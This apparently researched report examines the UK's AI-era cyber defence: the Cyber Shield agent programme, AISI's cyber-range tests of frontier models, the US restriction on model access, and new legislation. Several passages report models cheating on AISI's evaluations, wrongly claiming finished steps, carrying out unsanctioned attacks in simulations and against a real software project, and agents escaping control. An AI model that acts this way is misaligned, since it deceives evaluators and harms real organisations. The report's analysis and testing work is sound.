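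At the water company, an agent would begin by drafting advice for the engineer. Someone would have to show that blocking the gateway was safe before the agent could do it by itself. Chismon suggested that AI might analyse traffic logs to prove that an organisation knows every route clients use to connect. This could reveal, for instance, a contractor who used the gateway once a month. But he said more research is needed on how to prove that a supposedly low-risk action really is low-risk.

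Joint guidance from the NCSC and its foreign partners also advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks, according to New Business. The July vision is compatible with this advice if Cyber Shield gains its powers gradually. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes agents first identifying vulnerabilities and later progressing towards automated repair. The drawback is that people would still make most repairs for some years, while attackers would not face the same delay.

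### What existed by November 2026

In its annual review of 3 November, the NCSC presented Cyber Shield as a five-year programme. The start date is unclear, but if the five years run from the May lecture, the system should be working by 2031. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". That one-line description omits repairing vulnerabilities, which was central to Jarvis's speech, but the omission is weak evidence that the aim had changed.

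No separate budget for Cyber Shield had been found. Jarvis announced £90 million in April for cyber resilience more generally, including help for small and medium-sized businesses, but he did not connect it to Cyber Shield.

The NCSC planned to begin trials with network defenders in government and critical industries, choosing areas where the agents could have the largest and quickest effect. It would then move to products that companies could sell widely. Press reports of the July launch named no partner companies or trial sites. In September the NCSC was still preparing a "problem book" on AI for cyber defence.

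The annual review listed Project DROMOS separately. According to techUK, the project uses frontier AI to search government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential issues. This description fits the GC3 hackathons but might also fit the unnamed second pilot behind the October claim of more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

Jarvis had also promised a National Cyber Action Plan for the summer of 2026, which would set out what government and businesses should do together. This plan is separate from January's Government Cyber Action Plan. It is unconfirmed whether the government published the national plan on time.

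### Who would build and run it

GCHQ developed the original blueprint and contributes its intelligence about attackers. The NCSC, the part of GCHQ that works openly with companies, leads the design. By November the division of work with industry was clearer than in July. According to techUK, the NCSC would supply the core platform and the data, and industry would build the defensive tools.

In July, DSIT's role was to help set up ways for companies, universities and public bodies to join Cyber Shield. The government then abolished DSIT. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes its merger into a new business department, but by November the NCSC's partner on Cyber Shield was DCMS, the cyber minister's department.

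The AI companies had the least defined role. The government wanted to develop the system jointly with them, a larger commitment than selling access to a model. An AI company would have to adapt its model to networks it does not own, and might share the blame if an agent broke something. The July press reports did not mention any company accepting.

Those reports also described no role for the Government Cyber Unit, although government networks were to be among the first test sites. The unit sets departments' security policy, so it would presumably have to decide what agents may do on their systems. Private companies may also worry about a platform built by part of an intelligence agency, and would have to decide how much of their networks to make visible to it. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ thought the hardest task would be getting government, infrastructure operators and private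 industry to share intelligence in a way they trusted.

### The practitioners' objections

Security practitioners generally welcomed the plan but doubted it would be easy to carry out. Most of those quoted in the press work for companies that sell security products or services, so they may have a commercial interest in the programme. Haigh himself wrote that it faced "significant delivery challenges".

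In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of Forescout called for clear accountability for automated decisions. The NCSC says agents will work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators. Those limits define what an agent may do, but not who is accountable for harm it causes while staying within them. For example, a blue agent might disconnect a hospital's scanner after a mistaken NCSC warning. Under the January plan, the hospital's chief executive is accountable for the trust's cyber risk, but the NCSC would have sent the warning, one company would have built the agent and another would have trained its model. Making the chief executive responsible for all of this would be simple, but a cautious chief executive would then refuse to give the agent any power to act.

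Ferguson also warned that in hospitals, public services and the systems that control machinery, a wrong defensive action could do as much damage as an attack. The NCSC's main answer is to require reliable and explainable AI, and Chismon's approach of starting with advice makes that more practical. Explanations help engineers after a mistake but do not reverse its effects, such as a stopped ventilator, so the case for keeping a person in charge is strongest where an error could injure someone.

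Legacy systems are a harder problem. Michael Adjej of Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep defence well below machine speed, and that public bodies might struggle to pay for the agents. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell explained in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) that some older industrial equipment is hard to patch or cannot support modern security controls at all. Blocking malicious domains nationally could protect such equipment a little without modifying it. The NCSC accepts that automated repair cannot make up for insecure foundations, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). Many public bodies have old technology, and the NCSC also expects such organisations to fall behind and become more attractive targets, while well-resourced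 ones gain most from defensive AI.

Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the findings of a large scanner, or whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss". The NCSC proposes to automate both discovery and mitigation. It can already scan, but until it can also repair automatically, national scanning could lengthen departments' repair queues.

Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, doubted that the programme was aimed at the main problem. His teams commonly find weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems, which he thought an AI agent often would not flag. The NCSC's figures partly support him. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services, ITPro reported. Red agents could help with some of these, since a good one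 would try weak passwords and look for exposed services. They would do less to stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Chismon advised organisations not to wait for AI agents before improving their security by ordinary means.

### Off-the-shelf products and foreign models

Jarvis said that Britain would not secure "the central pillars of the UK state" by buying off-the-shelf products. He did not compare commercial tools with a purpose-built system, but there is a good argument for part of his claim. A supplier can protect its own customers, but it normally cannot use GCHQ's classified intelligence or make a rival's agents accept its warnings. Agents from different suppliers need shared data and common rules to work together, and no single company has much reason to provide these for its competitors.

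The NCSC had already said in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2.0* that it would deliver only what the market could not. By that principle, the government should build the platform and leave most of the agents to industry, roughly the division techUK described in November. Hospitals and water companies would still buy commercial products, but ones made to work with a public system, which is a more modest claim than the one Jarvis made in Glasgow.

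The NCSC also calls Cyber Shield a "sovereign" capability, though the frontier companies that Jarvis singled out, Anthropic and OpenAI, are American. Keast-Butler said in May that sovereignty did not have to mean "made in the UK" if the country managed its supply chains, dependencies and data carefully. Jarvis pointed to both companies' expansion in Britain, including Anthropic's plans for 800 employees there. But an office in London does not exempt a company's models from US export controls, such as those that interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June. The blog post *CYBERUK 2026* (2026) warned that the approach in Jarvis's speech could increase dependence on a few large firms and frontier AI providers.

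This dependence would be more serious for Cyber Shield than for the hackathons, where losing access to a model would delay a GC3 scan. A hospital whose blue agents lost their model overnight would lose a defence, and might by then have fewer staff who could do the work by hand. The NCSC could reduce the danger by designing agents that can switch to another supplier's model, or to a weaker one running on British computers. GC3's impression from scanning source code was that the workflow mattered more than the model, which gives some hope that switching would work. The NCSC would have to test each replacement in advance, because an agent that makes safe changes with one model may make unsafe ones with another.

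## United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the results when it advises network defenders. This works only while AISI has access to the models, and the US government interrupted that access in September 2026.

### From safety to security

The government founded the institute as the AI Safety Institute, part of DSIT, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of start-up funding. It had just over 30 staff in London by May 2024, when it published its first test results, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The five models tested could solve basic and some intermediate cyber challenges. None could manage complex work without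 human oversight, and some wrongly reported that they had finished steps.

The institute changed its name in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks and weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In its review of that year, AISI described the result as "a clearer, more focused remit". The research it later published was still fairly broad, covering fraud and child sexual abuse material, but also political persuasion, flattery by chatbots and productivity at work.

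In its July 2026 annual report, DSIT (2026) said the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The staff came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Bloomberg described the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute still pays its staff less than the companies whose models it tests. After the government abolished DSIT in July 2026, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office.

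### No power to demand a model or stop a release

AISI gets models before release through voluntary agreements with their developers. It has no legal power to demand a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). AISI also cannot stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in its tests. In his October speech, Narayan could only urge companies not to release systems they could not control. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but the October package put no obligation on AI developers, as Nuala Polo told ITPro.

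The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s influence depends on companies wanting to know what it finds. The Star reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. When AISI finds a gap, it tells the developer, which tries to fix it and reports back. The developer gets expert testing and AISI gets early access to the model, but the developer decides whether the fix is good enough.

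This gives AISI a reason to be tactful, because it will want access to the next model too. Its publications suggest that it is fairly blunt anyway, although the public can't tell what it leaves out. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

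Parliament has had some trouble questioning the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for a meeting in July 2026. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had not confirmed the request until September and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### The 32-step attack

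AISI's early cyber tests used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. In a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem, who worked on the tests, explained that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and included little of the monitoring that a real attacker would face. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services.

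One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack on it has 32 steps. A run starts just after an attacker has got into the network. The model then works alone, and most steps depend on something it gained earlier, such as a password that opens another machine. AISI compares the steps completed with the tokens used, since models often get further when allowed more tokens. A run counts as a solution only if the model reaches the end, but AISI can use the step count to distinguish a model that stops at step 28 from one that stops at step five.

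When a task has many steps, small differences in reliability at each step have a large effect on how often a model finishes. If the steps were independent and a model could not retry them, one that succeeded 96.3 per cent of the time at each step would finish about three runs in ten. Raising that rate to 98.4 per cent would double the number of finished runs. In real runs a model can retry a step, but a modest improvement in reliability can still appear as a large increase in the final score.

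In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability*, by Computing, quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. The following month a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three.

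The rise from three to six is weak evidence of progress, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in the newer version's favour almost one time in five if the two versions were equally good. Stronger evidence is that the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had solved it before. AISI noted that capability can jump between versions of the same model. An institute that tests a model only once, before launch, could miss such a jump.

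These ranges had no human defenders or defensive software and, according to AISI, no penalty for setting off alerts. A model could try hundreds of passwords in a minute without being blocked. A completed run therefore shows that a model can link the steps of an attack, but a security team might have stopped it partway through.

### How fast capability doubles

AISI also estimates how long a cyber task models can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon will usually fail at tasks that take an expert a day.

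In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend.

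A one-hour horizon grows to about 2 hours 50 minutes in a year if it doubles every eight months, and to nearly six hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. A government that planned its patching around the eight-month estimate would have expected less than half the progress implied by the 4.7-month one.

Neither estimate measures attacks on real organisations. AISI calls its set of tasks "narrow", and each attempt in the February estimate was limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from models making better use of a fixed number of tokens, which would still matter to defenders because attackers also have limited resources.

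### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review its security design. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. It has single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. AISI did not plant a route through Zero Energy, as it had done with The Last Ones.

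The model began on an attacker's computer with access to the network but no passwords for its domains. AISI gave it only one objective, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's main administrator. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

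On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two AI models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The widely reported time of five hours was for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a dozen runs cost roughly $2,000. The range took months of specialist work to build, so most of the cost of testing is in building tests that are hard enough.

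The result has several qualifications. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to the attack. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old clutter. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems directly. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that this amounted to starting from "assumed compromise".

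The router error weakens any claim about breaking in from outside, but it does not explain why GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets or human guidance might improve them. That is a fair description of the models, but it does not establish a minimum success rate against real networks, which may have active defenders.

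### Who measures and who advises

The NCSC published its own response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day. In it, Peter Haigh wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help. He added that the test result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

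AISI needed more than its range to reach that judgement. The NCSC knows how badly many real networks are protected because it helps organisations that have been attacked. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro. Haigh said the simulated network might be safer than many live ones, Infosecurity Magazine reported. In the same week, some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget.

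The NCSC also assesses what attackers are likely to do over the next few years. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, it judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and criminals the means to break into networks (the NCSC uses such phrases for set ranges of probability). A later assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the forecast to 2028. These assessments cover who will use a capability and against whom, which cannot be learned from testing a model.

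Findings can lose some of their caveats when they pass from one body to the other. Haigh expected openly downloadable models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027, because AISI had found such models four to six months behind the leaders. AISI's published range for the summer of 2026 was four to seven months. AISI also warned that the gap could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Haigh's forecast may well be right, and it is sensible to prepare for it, but it assumes that open models will make that kind of jump, which AISI declined to predict.

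In September 2025 the two bodies also wrote together about whether the methods for reporting software flaws could work for flaws in AI safeguards. In March 2026, AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a joint article on three defensive uses of AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Three months later, specialists from both bodies helped departments scan their code in the GC3 hackathons. AISI's knowledge of how to get the best out of a model, which it uses to measure the dangers of AI, is equally useful for finding flaws in departments' code.

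AISI and the NCSC also work together in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with initial funding of £8.22 million. The laboratory includes GCHQ, universities and industry, and studies AI's effect on national security. It is a research partnership and does not replace AISI's model tests or the NCSC's work on incidents.

AISI has announced formal partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Australian AI Safety Institute, but the NCSC appears in its announcements as a co-author and adviser. Two parts of one government can cooperate without a public agreement, and staff from the intelligence agencies presumably make this easier. Without one, however, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI must warn the NCSC about a dangerous result, or how quickly.

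That question became practical in July 2026, because AISI itself ran the test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. AISI described "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". By October it had changed its security measures and said more work remained. It ran the later Zero Energy tests without internet access.

### The American restriction

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access, although it had given the model to similar US bodies. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete wrote to Byrne's committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had the model. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

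The second stage concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber policy. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

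The US official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the surprise in London, but it may be compatible with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra if US agencies had finished with that model first. Under a request of this kind, Britain has to wait for the US to finish testing. If the American review lasts until launch day, Britain cannot test the model before release.

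On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days.

Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not show that AISI had regained access to their models. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera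 la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. That test shows that AISI had access to an OpenAI model, but not whether it had access to Anthropic's.

The terms of the return are unclear. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but also that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In his reported remarks, he did not say whether US agencies would still go first or whether Washington had agreed not to repeat its request.

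### Consent from a company and its government

De Zoete argued in defence that AISI could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". If rival models are similar, missing one does little harm. This argument has some merit, since GPT-6 Astra was among September's strongest models. But AISI's results from May showed that even two versions of the same model can differ, and the NCSC cannot base its advice about a new model on tests of another company's model.

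AISI can test some models without anyone's permission. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. AISI can also test a commercial model once the public can buy it, though its findings then come too late to change the release. Neither method would have worked for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to approved organisations in the US.

A British law could require companies to submit their models, but the American government could still influence when they did so. Suppose the law barred a company from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, and the White House then told the company to wait before submitting it. The company could satisfy both governments by launching late in Britain. AISI would get its test, but British departments that wanted to use the model to search their own code would have to wait.

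## United Kingdom: the abolition of the science and technology department in July 2026

DSIT housed both AISI and the Government Cyber Unit when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Burnham abolished the department within days and divided its work among three others.

The government described the main transfers on 22 July in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. The Government Digital Service went to DCMS, which put "Digital" back in its name. Science and innovation went to the business ministry, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The NCSC stayed in GCHQ.

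| Responsibility | Early July 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service, including the Incubator for AI | DSIT | DCMS |
| Cyber policy, including the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | DSIT | DCMS |
| Government Cyber Unit | DSIT | DCMS |
| GC3 | DSIT and NCSC jointly | DCMS and NCSC jointly |
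| Ownership of government-wide cyber risk | DSIT's permanent secretary | Unclear, possibly DCMS's permanent secretary |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | BIST |
| Technical advice and nationally important incidents | NCSC, in GCHQ | NCSC, in GCHQ |

Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It has an odd chain of command, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. Narayan, a minister, leads the taskforce, and Lord Vallance, the former science minister, chairs it. The taskforce answers to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, but Vallance reports directly to the prime minister and so could bypass Narayan if they disagreed.

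### Where cyber security went

The word "cyber" does not appear in the fact sheet. Claire Penketh of BCS, the professional body for IT, listed the first duties announced for DCMS. They did not include cyber security either, though she expected more duties to follow.

Job adverts suggest that the Government Cyber Unit moved from DSIT to DCMS. In February, the unit's *Cyber security in government* had placed it in DSIT. By August, DCMS was advertising for its own head of incident management. The advert described GC3 as part of the Government Cyber Unit, jointly sponsored by DCMS and the NCSC. Another jobs site listed the same DCMS post under the Government Digital Service. Job adverts are modest evidence, but the October announcements are consistent with them. DCMS was one of the four bodies that issued the Cabinet Office release of 12 October, and Narayan spoke that day of "the DCMS cyber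 minister".

The security staff and the digital service's engineers, whom Starmer had brought together in June 2025, therefore stayed together. The security staff had now changed ministries twice in 14 months.

### Who owns the government-wide risk

DSIT's permanent secretary had owned government-wide cyber risks since January. That post disappeared with the ministry, and in early December it was still unclear who had taken over ownership of those risks.

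DCMS's permanent secretary is the most likely successor, because departments escalate these risks through the Government Cyber Unit, which is now in DCMS. The Cabinet Office would also be a reasonable choice, because the cabinet secretary has more authority over other ministries than DSIT's permanent secretary had. But the cabinet secretary also has to run the civil service and might give these risks little time.

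The question mattered in practice by October. Criminals tried to exploit a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use, and the government took 32 of its services offline, according to LBC's *Streeting warns of 'increasingly sophisticated cyber attacks'*. AI agents were the first to find the flaw. Under the January plan, a weakness that so many organisations share would normally count as a government-wide risk.

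The government took 32 services offline, which suggests it could still act without a publicly named risk owner. GC3 and the NCSC exist to coordinate this kind of response, and both remained after the reorganisation. The risk owner has the slower work of finding out why so many services depended on the same software, deciding which of them to rebuild and persuading ministries to pay. In December, nobody outside government could tell who was responsible for this work.

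### The centre or a specialist ministry

Ministers justified the break-up by arguing that technology is not a separate sector of the economy and so does not belong in a separate ministry. They wanted AI near the prime minister because every ministry would have to use it, and they chose the Cabinet Office to lead its adoption across the civil service. Narayan said in October that Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table because the government took AI's risks seriously.

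In the same speech he recalled the factory laws of the early nineteenth century, which achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government created an inspectorate, initially with only four inspectors. The comparison is a good argument for expert public bodies such as AISI, but not for housing them in any particular ministry.

Part of the technology industry welcomed the change. Mark Boost of the cloud company Civo told ITPro, in *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, that he expected an AI minister with cabinet authority to have "real leverage" over other ministries. That may overstate Narayan's position. He attends Cabinet without being a full member, and Dods Political Intelligence notes that he works under more senior ministers in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, who control the spending. AI now has a more senior specialist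 minister than it did before July, but it has lost the secretary of state who oversaw it at the head of a whole department.

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how ministries work, opposed the abolition. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the old department could consider AI together with the infrastructure it runs on and the government's own digital strategy. Neither of Narayan's two departments has the Government Digital Service, which includes the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for government. As a result, the Cabinet Office now leads on adopting AI, while some of the people who build the tools work for DCMS.

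Dunlop also doubted that the centre would be more effective, since the digital service had struggled to modernise other ministries when it belonged to the Cabinet Office. This is her best argument, because the government had already tried the arrangement. However, she conceded that DSIT also lacked influence across government at the start. She thought Burnham should have backed the ministry instead of starting again with a costly and distracting reorganisation.

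People in the security industry worried more about the split between AI and cyber security. SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* quotes Grace Carter of the software company Elastic, who said cyber security had moved to a department "where it doesn't feature in the name or the primary remit". She asked whether AISI and the NCSC could keep working closely together under the new structure. Yogesh Agarwal of RightCue feared that guidance and accountability would become less joined up and that businesses would not know which department to deal with.

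The moves also had defenders. Jake Taylor of Filigran thought it made sense for cyber security to move with the digital service to a ministry that also handles telecoms. Carter herself saw an advantage in AISI's move, because the Cabinet Office could give it more influence over decisions that affect the whole government.

For the defence of government systems, the worry about AISI and the NCSC is probably exaggerated. The two bodies were already in different parts of government before July, and they still worked together in the June hackathons. The change separates AISI from the Government Cyber Unit, with which it used to share a permanent secretary. If AISI's specialists are needed for both a model test and a scan of government code, no single official below the centre of government can now decide which comes first.

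### Three ministers and a late plan

In October Narayan, Baroness Lloyd and Dan Jarvis took joint charge of using frontier AI to search for flaws, dividing the work in a way that reflects the new departmental structure. Narayan's side has AISI and its knowledge of the models. Lloyd's department has GC3 and the Government Cyber Unit. Jarvis holds the security brief and alone leads the wider programme against cyber attacks. The NCSC belongs to none of their departments, and most of the vulnerable systems belong to other ministries.

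The ministers' remit is also wider than the pilots. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Narayan as saying that the ministers would use AI to search for flaws, protect essential government systems and respond to threats. Protecting systems and responding to threats would require AI that works on live networks, but the hackathons tested only published code. The government said it would extend the programme, but it is unclear how many more departments had joined by December.

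Jarvis's programme depends on the National Cyber Action Plan, which covers the wider economy and was repeatedly delayed. The government first meant to publish it by the end of 2025, as a national cyber strategy. It postponed a launch in July 2026 when Starmer resigned, then missed a new date in mid-November. Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reported on 26 November that officials were aiming for 9 December. His sources were anonymous, but on 3 December the government publicly promised the plan for later that month.

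The Cabinet Office's 3 December announcement, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, previewed a ban on ransom payments by hospitals, councils, schools and operators of critical infrastructure. A council that cannot buy back its data would have to restore it from its own copies, so an unfixed flaw could become more expensive for it. The government hopes that criminals will lose interest in victims who cannot pay.

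According to the same announcement, the Budget set aside £154 million for cyber defence, including £60 million for Cyber Shield, the system of defensive agents. This was the first money publicly earmarked for the system, and it came five months after the NCSC published its outline.

In November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the government complacent and recommended a cabinet minister for national resilience and a chief resilience officer to make leadership clearer, according to ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*. Parliament could question a single cabinet minister more easily than three ministers who share the lead. But this minister would cover floods and power cuts as well as cyber attacks, and would still have to persuade other ministries to repair their systems.

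### Planning for incidents with AI agents

Narayan warned on 12 October that a breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. He cited an OpenAI agent that had got into an Australian government system. He announced that DCMS, the NCSC and AISI would work out how to respond to and contain incidents caused by AI agents.

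The Cabinet Office said such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally plan for, and could call for different first steps. If an agent escaped from an AI company's test and got into a benefits website, for example, GC3 would coordinate the affected departments, and the NCSC would take over if the incident became nationally important. AISI might know how the model behaves when blocked. But unlike in an attack by an ordinary criminal gang, the fastest way to stop the agent could be to phone the company running it. The plan therefore has to specify who makes that call, and what happens if the company refuses or cannot find every copy of the agent.

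The plan must also cover tests that the state runs. AISI was running the July test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. That experience makes AISI a valuable partner in the planning, but it is also a reason for another body to lead the response when one of AISI's own tests goes wrong.

A response plan is useful only if someone notices the incident. Neal Swaelens of Manifold Security, which sells AI security, told Infosecurity Magazine that companies were reporting breaches by AI agents months after they happened. These delays are real, and he wanted organisations to monitor agents so that they catch problems as they happen. By early December it was unclear how far the three bodies had got with their plan.

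### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules that Britain has imposed on its most critical services since 2018. DSIT proposed the bill, and DCMS took it over when it was halfway through Parliament. SC Media UK reported that lawyers at Pinsent Masons had warned that the reorganisation could delay a programme already expected to run towards 2029.

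DCMS brought 64 government amendments to the Bill it inherited, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. One set would let ministers create a scheme that could require companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. The Cabinet Office could therefore enforce part of a Bill that DCMS is responsible for. In *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, Howse (2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were also considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security.

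Members of the House of Lords wanted to go further:

- Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres, which ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* describes. Switching off a British data centre would not stop a model running abroad.
- Lord Tarassenko put forward three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, which has always relied on companies' consent.
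- Lord Birt wanted a single regulator, the Office for Cyber Resilience, because the Bill covers only 12 sectors and divides the work among many regulators. The government rejected the idea.

On 12 October the government said only that it would "explore" strengthening the Bill against AI risks, including agents that escape human control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the government for promising so little. She also told ITPro that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services. A hospital would then have to report that an agent had entered its records, but the AI company, which holds the logs of the agent's actions, might not have to report anything.

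A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This answered part of Polo's criticism, but left the details, including the practical duties, to secondary legislation after a consultation with industry.

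Accounts of the new powers differ. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a new clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems or require them to do so, and punish those that refused. The clause could cover an AI developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. In late November Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both may be describing the same clause, since investigators might need to inspect a company and test its model to learn what went wrong. If Smith's reading is right, Britain would be able to compel tests of at least the models that essential services depend on, a power AISI has never had.

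Smith objected that Parliament had very little time to examine such a broad power. She also feared that the power would make foreign companies slower to release models in Britain, and cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. Those delays came before the new clause, so they can't show what effect it would have. Any such delay would also affect the government's own defences, because departments would have to wait for the model before using it to search their code.

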